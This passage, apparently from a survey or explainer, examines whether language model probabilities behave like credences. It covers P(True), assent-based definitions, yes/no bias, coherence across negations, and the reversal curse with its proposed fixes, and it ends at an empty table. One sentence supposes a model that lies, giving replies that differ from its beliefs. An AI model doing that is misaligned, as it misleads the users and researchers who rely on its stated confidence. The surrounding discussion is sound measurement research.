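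They first tried allowing for listeners who miss things, which makes repetition useful, but this didn't explain the reversal. Allowing for explanations that make a later conclusion easier to process might explain it, though they haven't worked out when the effect should occur. Errors in the models' probabilities could also be responsible. Whatever the cause, anyone who wants to infer what is true from what people say needs a good model of $P(c \mid s)$, and a well-motivated one predicted an effect in the wrong direction.

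Language models may not use a consistent version of $P(c \mid s)$. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 recent models on sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Such a sentence can be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it. They compared what the models would say in a given situation with the situations the models inferred from what a speaker said. If a speaker's evidence supported a claim that she disbelieved, the models would have asserted only the opposite of the claim. But when given the paradoxical sentence, the models inferred that such a speaker could have said it.

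### Checking the marks of a credence

How far a class probability behaves like a credence depends on which requirement one checks.

The probabilities of the reply classes sum to 1 if the classes don't overlap and cover every reply, but those classes include hedges, refusals and irrelevant replies. Credences in the possible capitals should sum to 1 without these, yet in the table Canberra and Sydney total only 0.73. Rescaling the capitals' probabilities makes them sum to 1 but doesn't change the odds between them, which will still be wrong if people report some facts more often than others.

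*Additivity.* The probability that a reply names either Canberra or Sydney is 0.63 + 0.10 = 0.73, as the rules require. But the credence in "Canberra or Sydney" should be 1, because in the example one of the two cities must be the capital. The probability that a reply states this disjunction is different again, close to 0. The sum and the credence agree only if every reply picks exactly one possibility. Hedges don't do this, and neither do answers that entail one another.

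The probability that Canberra is *not* the capital could be calculated from the replies in at least three ways. Replies that say Canberra is not the capital have a probability near 0, replies that name another city have 0.10, and replies that don't name Canberra have 0.37. Only 0.10 is right here, because nobody in the example hedges when the capital is Sydney. Under the other set of assumptions that fit the same totals, the right value would be 0.30. So the reply distribution doesn't define a credence in the negation until someone chooses a rule for treating the hedges.

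*Responding to evidence.* New text in the prompt can change a class probability through either factor of the formula. An instruction such as "Don't answer unless you're certain" contains no evidence about Australia, but it might raise the rate of hedging from 30% to 60% and so lower the class probability of Canberra from 0.63 to 0.36. Evidence for a proposition can also lower its class probability. If an article has just mentioned "Canberra, the Australian capital", the next sentence may be less likely to state that Canberra is the capital, although the reader now has more reason to believe it. An ideal model's class probability updates correctly when writers always state the fact, both before and after the evidence arrives, because it then equals $P(s)$ both times.

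### The case for caution

Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute credences to models generally mean it literally. Many of them want models to be honest about their own confidence, which takes more than calibrated numbers, since a model could produce those by imitating a calibrated person. Literal attributions are false if models have no credences, and they can be false if models have credences that the measurements fail to track.

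To assess the measurements, they look for a principle that connects output probabilities to credences, using the question "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" The simplest principle equates the credence that he did with the probability of "Yes". This ignores "yes", "sure" and "absolutely", so the second principle adds up the probabilities of all the affirmative replies, as a class probability does. But the model also gives some probability to irrelevant tokens such as "triangle", so the probabilities of the affirmative and negative replies don't sum to 1. The third principle rescales them so that they do, on the grounds that "triangle" expresses no attitude towards the claim.

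Keeling and Street reply that "probably", "perhaps" and "unlikely" do express attitudes, so that reason for dropping a token doesn't apply to them. But they see no obvious way to combine the probability of such a word with the degree of confidence it expresses. Suppose the model gives "Yes" 0.70, "probably" 0.12 and "No" 0.18. Counting "probably" as an affirmative gives 0.82, and dropping it gives 0.80. Treating it as a report of 75% confidence and averaging gives 0.79. But if the word describes the model's confidence, the credence is around 0.75 however rarely the model says it. The numbers also change if the question is reworded without changing its meaning, as in "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?"

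They are more open to sampling many answers and using the share that agree as a measure of credence, provided the sampling settings don't distort the model's probabilities. But they argue that this method lacks an account of why the distribution of answers should reflect the model's credences.

They don't think evidence from inside the models settles the matter either. Separate classifiers can use a model's internal activity to predict better than chance whether a statement is true. This suggests the model represents something related to truth. But the representation might not function as a belief, and even if it does, it might not come in degrees.

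### When the class probability can stand in for a credence

The best reply is to give up the general claim and choose settings where the probability that the model says something is close to the probability that it is true. A suitable question has one reading and a set of mutually exclusive answers. The prompt contains a few example questions with short, correct, unhedged answers, so the text looks like a quiz written by someone who knows the answers and always gives them. The model is a base model sampled at the training temperature, and it answers without reasoning first. Under these conditions, $P(c_s \mid s)$ should be close to 1 and the probability of a false answer close to 0, which makes the class probability approximately $P(s)$.

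This partly provides the account that Keeling and Street ask for. Training favours calibrated predictions of what a writer will say, and in a quiz the writer gives the correct answer. The examples in the prompt also make words like "probably" rare, so how one counts them matters less. Negations and disjunctions still have almost no probability as replies, but one can define their values by adding up the probabilities of the answers that make them true.

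Variation between prompts is harder to dismiss. Averaging over several wordings would treat it as measurement error, like repeating a question to a person whose answers fluctuate. Keeling and Street point out that this would need its own justification, because averaging doesn't show that the numbers scatter around a credence. The reply also leaves open whether the model has a mental state of confidence, and supports only the weaker claim that, for this set of answers, the number can serve as a credence.

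One can check whether an answer's probability reflects the model's credence in a given setting by changing the apparent writer while keeping the evidence about the fact the same. Suppose "Canberra" has a class probability of 0.90 in a quiz with an answer key and 0.60 in a forum thread where strangers guess at capitals. Neither setting gives evidence about Australia's capital, so the 0.30 drop comes from what the model predicts each kind of writer would write.

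## Asking a model whether a statement is true

Hardly any model would reply "It isn't Melbourne" when asked for Australia's capital, so the probability of that reply is no guide to whether the statement is true. A better guide is the probability that the model answers "yes" when the prompt gives the statement and asks whether it is true.

Kadavath and colleagues used this readout in 2022 to have models check their own answers, and called it P(True). It works as follows:

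1. Put a statement in the prompt, or a question with a proposed answer.
2. Ask whether it is true, and request a one-word reply.
3. Read the next-token probabilities. Add up those of every token that spells "yes", with or without a capital letter or a leading space, and do the same for "no".
4. Divide the total for "yes" by the total for "yes" and "no" together.

As an invented example, suppose the statement is that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and the model assigns a probability of 0.70 to "Yes", 0.06 to "yes", 0.11 to "No" and 0.03 to "no". The other 0.10 goes to tokens such as "The". The total is 0.76 for yes and 0.14 for no, so P(True) is 0.76/(0.76 + 0.14) = 0.84.

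Asking a model whether a statement is true avoids the need to group free-form answers by meaning, because the relevant replies are few and known in advance. The readout also gives a number for any statement one can write down, including negations, disjunctions such as "It's Canberra or Sydney", vague claims such as "She was born in the 1960s", and claims that specify which Clay Matthews they are about.

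Step 4 makes the probabilities of "yes" and "no" sum to 1 for each question. The probabilities of a statement and its negation may still not sum to 1, because the model is asked about each in a separate question.

### The original results and later ones

Kadavath and colleagues tested base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, school mathematics, story completion and programming. Each model wrote an answer at temperature 1 and then judged whether it was correct. P(True) was well calibrated when the prompt contained worked examples, and less so without them. Adding more examples improved calibration much more than AUROC. Larger models judged answers better, and their judgments improved faster with size than their answers did.

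The judgments also improved when the prompt included several of the model's other answers to the same question. This variant partly measures class probability, because the model can use how often its answers agree, such as when nine of the ten listed are "Canberra". Even so, this variant detected errors less well than semantic entropy in Farquhar and colleagues' experiment.

Other later results are mixed. Some of Ilia and Aziz's comparisons gave good results, but Müller and colleagues found poor calibration in instruction-tuned and reasoning models. The good calibration reported in 2022 came from base models given worked examples, and it doesn't seem to carry over to assistants in general.

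### The same claim scored as a string

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) argues against treating a model's answers to questions as interchangeable with the probabilities it assigns to strings. In *If Probable, Then Acceptable?*, Orth, Mondorf and Plank (2025) illustrate how much the two can differ. They tested four instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families on 144 sentences of the form "If A, then B", set in 12 everyday scenarios.

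Orth and colleagues had each model rate from 0 to 100 how probable B was, supposing A. They also gave the model the scenario and A, and computed the string probability of B as the continuation. The rank correlation between the rating and the string probability was only 0.22 to 0.33, depending on the model. Length explains little of this weakness, since the correlation was still only 0.27 to 0.38 in magnitude when they used a per-token measure instead.

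One of their examples suggests why. "If Mark is wearing socks, then his TV will be working" is probably true, since most televisions work whether or not their owners are wearing socks. But few people who mention Mark's socks would go on to say that his TV will be working, so the string is improbable.

The experiment used ratings that the models wrote out, not the probability of "yes". The weak correlation shows that the two readouts measure different things, but it doesn't show which is closer to a credence, because the experiment had no correct probabilities to compare either readout with.

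### Defining credence as assent

In *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024), Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues propose defining a model's credence in a statement in terms of how likely the model is to agree with it. They call this the Minimal Assent Connection.

They add up the probabilities of all the replies to "Is it the case that $p$?" that assent, such as "yes", "yeah" and "indeed", and call the total $as(p)$. To leave out replies that avoid the question, they compare assent with dissent and ignore everything else:

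$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)},$$

where $ds(p)$ is the total probability of replies that dissent. P(True) as computed above is what they call the Yes-No approximation, which counts only "yes" and "no".

Keeling and Street considered the same ratio and objected that it ignores replies such as "probably". Hofweber and colleagues leave such replies out on purpose. A model that says "I'm certain" should have a high credence, and we can check whether it does only if the credence doesn't depend on how often the model says "I'm certain".

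There is a fair reason to count only "Yes" and "No" replies, but doing so makes the measured credence depend on conversational style. Suppose a model replies "Yes" with probability 0.60, "No" with 0.10 and "I doubt it" with 0.30. Leaving out "I doubt it" gives a credence of 0.60/0.70, or about 0.86, while counting it as dissent gives 0.60. Leaving it out therefore gives a higher credence to a model that disagrees politely than to one that says "No".

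They argue for the definition by pointing out that it applies to every proposition and uses only the model's own probabilities. They also find it natural that a model should be more likely to say "yes" the more strongly it believes something, all else being equal. I think this is the weakest part of the argument, because it supports only a correlation between the probability of "yes" and credence, whereas the definition needs them to be equal. Someone who is 90% sure that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and who wants to give the right answer, says "yes" every time, so the definition would assign them a credence of 1.

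Hofweber and colleagues don't apply the definition to every model. On their view, a belief is a state that is supposed to be true, so a false belief is defective simply because it is false. The internal states of a base model are only supposed to help predict text, and a false representation can do that well if the text is false too. They conclude that base models generally have no beliefs, but that training for truthfulness can produce them, for instance when raters reward true replies. In the evidence on calibration, base models are the ones whose class probabilities best match their accuracy. This is surprising if they have no beliefs, but it doesn't contradict the conclusion, because a number can be calibrated without being anyone's degree of belief.

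The definition also doesn't require the credences in a statement and its negation to sum to 1. People can have incoherent credences, so Hofweber and colleagues treat coherence as something a rational believer ought to achieve, not as part of what a credence is. They rely on the philosopher James Joyce's 1998 theorem. In the theorem, inaccuracy is based on the squared distance between each credence and the proposition's truth value, which is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false.

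Suppose someone has a credence of 0.70 in a claim and 0.60 in its negation. Measured as the sum of squared errors, their inaccuracy is 0.30² + 0.60² = 0.45 if the claim is true and 0.70² + 0.40² = 0.65 if it is false. Lowering both credences by 0.15, to 0.55 and 0.45, makes them coherent and reduces the inaccuracy to 0.405 and 0.605, so the new pair is closer to the truth in both cases. Joyce proved that every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that is more accurate whichever claims are true. Anyone who aims at the truth therefore has a reason to be coherent, and Hofweber and colleagues extend this argument to models trained for truthfulness.

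They point out that the text models first learn from contradicts itself, so a model that reproduces it faithfully will be incoherent too. An incoherent pair of answers may therefore show that the model predicts contradictory text well, rather than that it fails to be rational. To distinguish the two, they suggest training models from scratch on text with a known amount of contradiction. According to their summary of a companion study, the probabilities of a model trained this way appeared to track the incoherence of its training text.

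### "Yes" is also something a model says

The definition covers only what Hofweber and colleagues call revealed belief. It fails for a model that can lie, because such a model's replies can differ from what it believes. The same problem can arise without lying. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argue that a model asked about its beliefs probably doesn't look inward and report what it finds. It only has to give a reply that fits its training. Anything the prompt includes or omits can affect that reply, so no prompt can show what the model "really" thinks independently of context. They note that experiments on people have the same difficulty.

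The probability of "yes" therefore depends on how readily the model says "yes" as well as on whether the statement is likely to be true. Unlike with most replies, one can test for this without knowing the right answer. Let $p$ be the probability that the statement is true, and suppose the model says "yes" with probability $a$ to a true statement and $b$ to a false one. The probabilities of "yes" for the statement and for its negation are

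$$s = pa + (1-p)b, \qquad n = (1-p)a + pb.$$

Adding them eliminates the unknown $p$ and gives $s + n = a + b$. If $a$ is 0.98, $b$ is 0.20 and $p$ is 0.60, the two probabilities are 0.67 and 0.51. Their sum, 1.18, exceeds 1 because the model leans towards "yes".

A sum of 1 is less informative. If $a$ = 0.80 and $b$ = 0.20, the sum is 1 for every statement, but a statement with a 0.90 probability of being true gets only 0.74.

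Such leans can be very large. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) turned off reasoning where they could and asked 29 models yes/no questions about what follows from sentences with words such as "probably" and "might". For example, if someone might be at a party, it doesn't follow that they probably will be. The table shows six of the models' accuracy on questions without a negation.

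| Model | Right answer is "yes" | Right answer is "no" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 99.7% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 90.5% | 13.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.4% | 64.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.2% | 87.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7% | 98.0% |
| Granite 3.2 8B | 40.6% | 90.9% |

The smallest Qwen3 model answers "yes" to nearly every question, while Granite tends to answer "no", so no single correction would work for all models. Hasan and colleagues also measured each model's accuracy separately on questions whose correct answer is "yes" and those whose correct answer is "no", this time including negated questions, and took the lower of the two as its score. Only nine of the 29 models scored above 50%.

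Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy depended heavily on the form of the negation. It was right 78.1% of the time when the question began "Is it incorrect that" or "Is it invalid to conclude that". With "not correct" and "not valid" instead, it was right 20.8% of the time, and its share of "yes" answers rose from 10.0% to 66.4%. This is partly because, in English, "Is it not correct that Canberra is the capital?" usually invites agreement, so someone who thinks Canberra is the capital can reasonably answer "yes". A fair test has to put the negation inside the statement, as in "Is it true that Canberra is not the capital?"

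### Ten linked questions

Li and colleagues phrased their negations this way in September 2026. Each of their 160 items has three possible labels, exactly one of which applies. For 100 items, the task is to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. For the other 60, it is to decide whether passages from a biomedical study support answering the research question with yes, no or maybe.

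For each label X, there are three yes/no questions: whether the label is X, whether it is not X, and whether it is Y or Z, the other two labels. The tenth question is which label applies. Every question includes the label definitions and a statement that exactly one label applies, so the rules of probability determine how the ten answers should be related.

They tested Jev, the commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B with its reasoning turned off. For Qwen they read the first-token probabilities of "yes" and "no", as in P(True). The table shows how far the answers were from each rule on average, ignoring the direction of the error.

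| What should hold | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B, first token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "X" and "not X" sum to 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 |
| "X" and "Y or Z" sum to 1 | 0.054 | 0.343 |
| "X", "Y" and "Z" sum to 1 | 0.141 | 0.319 |
| "Y or Z" equals "Y" plus "Z" | 0.138 | 0.158 |
| "not X" equals "Y or Z" | 0.060 | 0.106 |
| "X" gets the same from yes/no and from choosing | 0.091 | 0.131 |

Qwen's errors are large enough to make its answers contradictory. In 196 of 480 pairs of a statement and its negation, it gave both a probability below 0.5, and in only 4 pairs did it give both a probability above 0.5. The average probability was 0.11 for "the label is entailment" and 0.42 for "the label is not entailment", although one of the two must be true.

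Li and colleagues also had Qwen write out its probabilities as numbers. The sum of the probabilities for a statement and its negation then differed from 1 by 0.122 on average, less than half as much as before. The average sum was 1.05, compared with 0.74 for the first-token probabilities. Both methods used the same model and statements, so if Qwen has a single credence in each statement, at least one method misrepresents it.

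Qwen stated only eight different probabilities in 960 answers, and 70% of the answers were either 0.95 or 0.05. A model that answers 0.95 to a statement and 0.05 to its negation is coherent, however strong or weak the evidence. This helps explain why only 11.9% of Qwen's stated pairs were incoherent by more than 0.1, compared with 19.0% for Jev. Qwen's average error was still about twice as large, because the errors it did make were large.

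### Looking for the cause

Li and colleagues checked whether something other than coherence could explain Jev's better results. Very confident answers leave less room for error, so they compared pairs where both systems gave similar probabilities to the original statement. On those pairs, Jev's error was 0.028 and Qwen's was 0.257. They also left out the labels "contradiction" and "negative", whose negations are double negatives that a model might misread. This increased the difference, with errors of 0.057 for Jev and 0.385 for Qwen.

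Jev's answers vary slightly when one repeats a question. That variation would make a coherent system miss by about 0.013 on average, a fifth of the miss measured for Jev, so most of Jev's error isn't random noise. Jev gave "the label is X" an average probability of 0.380, but the average over the three labels should be one third. The excess of 0.047 counts once when one adds the probabilities of a statement and its negation, but three times when one adds those of all three labels, which explains why the three sum to 1.14.

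In both systems, the sum of the probabilities for a statement and its negation varied between statements, so a constant lean towards "yes" or "no" doesn't explain the results. Qwen's sum averaged 0.53 for "entailment" but was usually close to 1 for "contradiction". Jev's averaged 1.13 where it was least sure about the statement and 1.01 where it was most sure. Correcting for the average lean would therefore still leave many individual statements with incoherent probabilities.

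Asking a yes/no question about each label and asking for a choice among all three produce different probabilities, which matters when comparing readouts. Rescaling the three yes/no probabilities to sum to 1, as Jev's choice probabilities always do, didn't eliminate the gap for either model. The gap rose from 0.091 to 0.096 for Jev and fell from 0.131 to 0.085 for Qwen.

The experiment lacks a paraphrase control, because each question has only one wording. If rewording "the label is X" without changing its meaning shifts the probability by 0.06, then a sum for "X" and "not X" that is off from 1 by 0.064 may have nothing to do with negation. Li and colleagues acknowledge this. Jev's probabilities for "not X" and "Y or Z", which make the same claim here, differed by 0.060, and an earlier audit of Jev found that negating a question caused no more inconsistency than paraphrasing it. Qwen's error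 of 0.293 is nearly three times the difference between its probabilities for "not X" and "Y or Z", so wording alone is unlikely to explain it.

A control would word the statement and its negation in several ways, then average the model's probabilities for each. If the two averages summed to 1, the problem would be sensitivity to wording, and averaging would reduce it. If they still did not sum to 1, the problem would be how the model handles negation or its preference for one reply. In both cases the single-prompt numbers fail as credences, because a credence belongs to the proposition and should be the same for any wording.

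Passing all these tests wouldn't make the probabilities useful. Li and colleagues point out that a system could satisfy all the rules without reading the text, by giving every label a probability of 1/3 and every complement 2/3. Both systems did better than that. The label with the highest yes/no probability was the reference label for 63.8% of the items with Jev and 56.3% with Qwen.

### The report about GPT-5

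Results from one model on 160 items can't show how coherent language models are in general. Li and colleagues mention another study, *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026), in which GPT-5 was given a task about political events that people had already done, with profiles matched to the human participants. GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its negation summed to 1 almost exactly, whereas the people's often did not.

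GPT-5 was not fully coherent, as it committed single conjunction and disjunction fallacies. For example, it is a single conjunction fallacy to rate "rain and snow" as more probable than "snow" but less probable than "rain". This breaks the rule that a claim is never more probable than what it entails. People also committed the double conjunction fallacy, rating the conjunction above both of its parts, but GPT-5 never did.

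Hasan and colleagues dispute the conclusion that GPT-5 has a consistent internal model of probability. They point out that the study asked for numerical ratings in a single fixed format, while their own results show that yes/no answers change with the wording of the question. But they didn't test GPT-5 itself, and the nearest model they tested, GPT-5.4-mini, tended to answer "no".

The two findings are compatible because they concern different readouts. A model that writes 70% for an event can reach 30% for its negation by subtracting from 100, if it recognizes the two as opposites. The probability of "yes" as a first token involves no such calculation, and in Qwen it was much less coherent than the written numbers. GPT-5's result is therefore good evidence about the probabilities it states on that task, but almost no evidence about its P(True).

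### When a model rejects its own answer

Another comparison is between what a model writes and what it accepts as true. A model asked for the capital of Australia may answer "Sydney", then answer "no" when asked whether Sydney is the capital. Even a perfectly coherent model would regularly give such seemingly contradictory answers.

Suppose the class probabilities are 0.60 for Canberra, 0.30 for Sydney and 0.10 for Melbourne, and that each city's P(True) equals its class probability. At a temperature of 1, the model writes "Sydney" or "Melbourne" 40% of the time. Both have a P(True) below 0.5, so it rejects 40% of its answers. If it always wrote its most probable answer, it would reject none of them. The rejection rate is therefore weak evidence about coherence unless one also knows how the model chose its answers and how probable they were.

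Adding up P(True) over rival answers can test whether it behaves like a coherent credence. Suppose a model gave 0.90 to Canberra, 0.70 to Sydney and 0.50 to Melbourne as the capital of Australia. These values sum to 2.10, but coherent credences could sum to at most 1, since at most one of the three cities can be the capital.

Kadavath and colleagues report that models tended to rate their own samples as too plausible, which made those samples harder to judge than other answers. Even so, keeping only the answers with a P(True) above 0.5 raised accuracy on the tasks in the study.

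The leniency may arise because the model draws on the same training to write an answer and to check it. This is a simpler explanation than a preference for its own work, since the model had no way in this setup to tell text it had written from text that someone else had supplied. If a model writes "Sydney" because the city often appeared alongside "Australia" in its training data, the same association can lead it to judge "Sydney" correct when it checks the answer. P(True) is then likely to miss the same errors that inflate the answer's class probability.

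## Knowledge tied to a name or a direction

Class probability and P(True) both assume that a model has one degree of confidence in a fact, however one asks about it. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, suspect that this is an example of a general failure in which a model that learns a fact in one order often can't produce it in the other.

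People usually describe the reversal curse as training on "A is B" without learning "B is A". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a fair test needs the proper inverse relation, such as "son of" for "mother of" when the child is a man. Swapping the two terms isn't always valid, since "Canberra is a city" doesn't imply "A city is Canberra".

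### Invented celebrities and real parents

Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about people who don't exist, so that it couldn't have met them before. They used three sets of 30 facts. One set put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and one put the description first. The third gave each fact in both orders, in separate documents, to help the model learn that such facts are reversible. Each fact came in 30 paraphrases per order. The test prompts used wordings that were not in the training data. The largest GPT-3 got these percentages exactly right:

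| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

(The 50.0% is low partly because a description is harder to match exactly than a name.)

A model that fails to write the right name could still give it a slightly higher probability than other names. Berglund and colleagues tested this by comparing the log-probability of the right name with that of a random name from the training data, for four model sizes with three training runs each. None of the 12 runs showed a significant difference. In 11 of them the right name was slightly less probable on average, but the runs used the same 30 facts, so they aren't 12 independent tests.

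The models could, however, reverse a fact that was in the prompt. Given a statement in one order and three worked examples of reversal, all four sizes of GPT-3 scored 100% in both directions, except the smallest, which scored 96.7% in one. The failure therefore concerns facts stored in the models' weights.

To test real facts, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities. It named a parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then asked for a child of each parent, allowing ten attempts per pair, and GPT-4 named the celebrity for 33% of the pairs. The 79% covers all the questions about parents, while the 33% covers only pairs in which GPT-4 had already named the parent, so the comparison on those pairs is 100% against 33%.

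This second experiment provides weaker evidence about the cause, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each fact appeared in each order in GPT-4's training text. Articles about a film star often mention the star's mother, while few texts begin with the mother. GPT-4's developers may also have trained it to withhold information about private people, but Meta's Llama 1 base models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

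### Why calibration doesn't reveal the problem

Suppose there are 30 names, all equally likely, each with its own description. After each name, a model gives the right description a probability of 0.97 and spreads the other 0.03 evenly over the wrong ones. If these numbers were coherent credences, Bayes' theorem would fix the reverse direction:

$$P(\text{name} \mid \text{description}) = \frac{0.97 \times 1/30}{1/30} = 0.97.$$

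The denominator is 1/30 because each description is then as likely overall as any other. A model with the reversal curse might give each name about 0.03 instead. *The Factorization Curse* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a failure to learn the same joint distribution under different factorizations. One can compute the probability of A and B together as $p(A)\,p(B \mid A)$ or as $p(B)\,p(A \mid B)$, and the results should agree.

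The model's probabilities form a valid distribution over strings, and the two numbers conflict only if we read both as confidence in the same proposition.

Calibration can't detect it either, because the model in the example is perfectly calibrated in both directions. Its leading answer has a probability of 0.97 and is right 97% of the time in one direction, and has a probability of 0.03 and is right 3% of the time in the other.

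### Why the reverse direction goes missing

In the explanation Berglund and colleagues sketch, a weight update on "A is B" may alter the model's representation of A so that it carries information about B. Altering the representation of B to carry information about A would also make sense, but the update depends only on how well the model predicted B after A.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, prove a version of this for a transformer with one layer. (Transformers are the networks behind current language models.) In their simplified network, all knowledge sits in a matrix $W$, with a column for each input and a row for each output. For an entity $s$ and a relation $r$, the scores of the possible answers are

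$$\tfrac{1}{2} W z_s + \tfrac{1}{2} W z_r,$$

where the vectors $z_s$ and $z_r$ represent the entity and the relation. Learning that Alice's husband is Bob raises the entry in Alice's column and Bob's row. The question "Who is Bob's wife?" depends on the entry in Bob's column and Alice's row, and training on husbands alone leaves that entry no higher than those of the other wives. Every wife gets the same score, just as GPT-3 found the right name no more probable than a random one.

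Others blame the training objective, since a model trained to predict the next word never has to predict an earlier word from a later one. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on a reversal task for GLM, which is trained to fill in blanks, and 0% for Llama.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, separate the order of the names from the meaning of the relation. They trained small models from scratch on invented families. Some texts stated that A was the father of B but never that B was the son of A. In the best conditions, the models still answered "Who is the son of A?" correctly over 95% of the time. This required learning that "father" and "son" are inverses, but A still came before B, as in training. Accuracy dropped substantially when the order of the names was reversed as well. A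 diffusion model, which doesn't have to generate text from left to right, showed no such drop.

The left-to-right objective can't be the whole cause of the reversal curse. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, replaced each person's name with a single learned vector and trained ordinary left-to-right transformers on facts about these vectors. The training data gave many facts in both directions and the test facts in only one. The models learned to reverse the test facts, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98. Mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1 divided by the right answer's rank, so 1 means the right answer always came first. Accuracy fell to 0% when two-token names replaced the vectors.

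Wang and Sun conjecture that the network fails to bind the two roles a person can play. Its lower layers represent the person mentioned in the input, and its upper layers represent the person it is about to name. If nothing connects these representations, the network processes Tom Cruise the subject of a question and Tom Cruise the answer as if they were two different people.

They also suspect interference between people with similar names. Let $a$ and $b$ be the representations of two people, and let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be the patterns of activity that their names cause in the layer below. With loss $L$ and step size $\eta$, one training step changes $a$ by

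$$\Delta a = -\eta\,\|\alpha\|^2\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} \;-\; \eta\,(\alpha \cdot \beta)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}.$$

The first term corrects errors about the first person, while the second changes $a$ in response to errors about the other person. The second term is zero only if the two patterns don't overlap, so learning about Mary Stone can disturb what the network has stored about Mary Smith.

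To test both ideas, Wang and Sun built a network that predicts representations of people instead of words. It could reverse facts, but its performance fell as more people shared each first or last name. With 20 people per name, the deeper versions' performance fell to nearly zero. Giving every distinct name its own entry in a memory layer helped a lot. That fix relies on each name belonging to a different person, and they warn that it would hinder learning when one thing has two names.

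### Remedies

According to Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, adding reversed sentences to the training data can work, but it may distort the statistics of the language or require people to write paraphrases. Another option is to change the training objective. BICO, a fine-tuning method from *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, raised Llama's accuracy on a reversal task by about 70 percentage points.

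Coda-Forno and colleagues tested two objectives of this kind. The first trains a masked model to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. The second keeps a left-to-right model but puts a copy of each sentence, with some words removed, before the full sentence, which trains the model to restore the missing words. Models trained on ordinary next-word prediction scored close to 0% on the reverse questions. In the table, A is the entity that the reverse question asks for.

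| Test | Masked model | Left-to-right with gapped copies | A never hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The second and third rows compare different models as well as different objectives, so the gap between the first two columns may not come from the objective. The last column is more informative because it shows that a model learned to produce A from B only if training had sometimes made it predict A.

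Coda-Forno and colleagues then examined the repaired models and found that a fact and its reverse had very different internal representations. They also trained a linear classifier to tell, from the difference between two representations, whether they belonged to a fact and its reverse or to two separate facts. For the left-to-right model, it couldn't distinguish reversals from pairs of unrelated facts. For the masked model, it confused reversals mainly with pairs of facts about the same subject. This suggests that the models stored each direction as a separate entry, although a linear test can't exclude a more complicated connection. If the entries are separate, nothing keeps them in agreement, so correcting one later could leave the other unchanged, even though the model now answers correctly in both directions.

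Ma and colleagues propose a remedy that adds no reversed facts. Their "identity bridge" consists of sentences with no new information, such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". A stripped-down case with one couple shows why these could help. Suppose training sets three entries of the matrix to 1 and leaves the fourth, $x$, free:

| | Input Alice | Input Bob |
| --- | --- | --- |
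| Output Alice | 1 | $x$ |
| Output Bob | 1 | 1 |

In this simple network, gradient descent favours the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure that tends to be low for matrices with a simple pattern. The norm is $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ at $x = 0$ and reaches its minimum of 2 at $x = 1$, so the preference for simplicity fills in the missing fact that Bob's wife is Alice.

With 100 invented couples, the method raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, on reverse questions from near 0% to about 50%. Accuracy approached 100% when the "names" were one-token numbers but was only 10% for three-token names. The sentence "The name of Alice is Alice" didn't work, although it is just as uninformative as the version about Alice's husband. The model also learned a shortcut from the added sentences and sometimes answered that the wife of Bob is Bob.

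### Failing to recall and failing to recognize

Larger and newer models store most of the facts but have trouble recalling them in one direction. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it after reading the original article up to the point where the answer appears. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, two in the original direction and two in reverse. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 stored 95% to 98% of the facts. But without reasoning first, the best models couldn't recall 25% to 33% of them.

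Reverse questions were harder than direct ones when the models had to produce the answer, but no harder when they could choose it from a list. Letting the models reason before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had stored but couldn't recall without reasoning, with particularly large gains on reverse questions. This may be because reasoning lets a model list candidates and check each one in the direction it learned. To find Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, for example, it could list actors and recall who their mothers are.

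Smaller models can also recognize answers they can't recall, but not always. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned six chat models on Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities, then tested them with open questions and four-option multiple-choice questions. The table shows two of the models. Scores for open questions measure how much of the reference answer's wording appears in the reply, and scores for multiple choice are accuracies.

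| Model, order in training | Open: give description | Open: give name | Choose description | Choose name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
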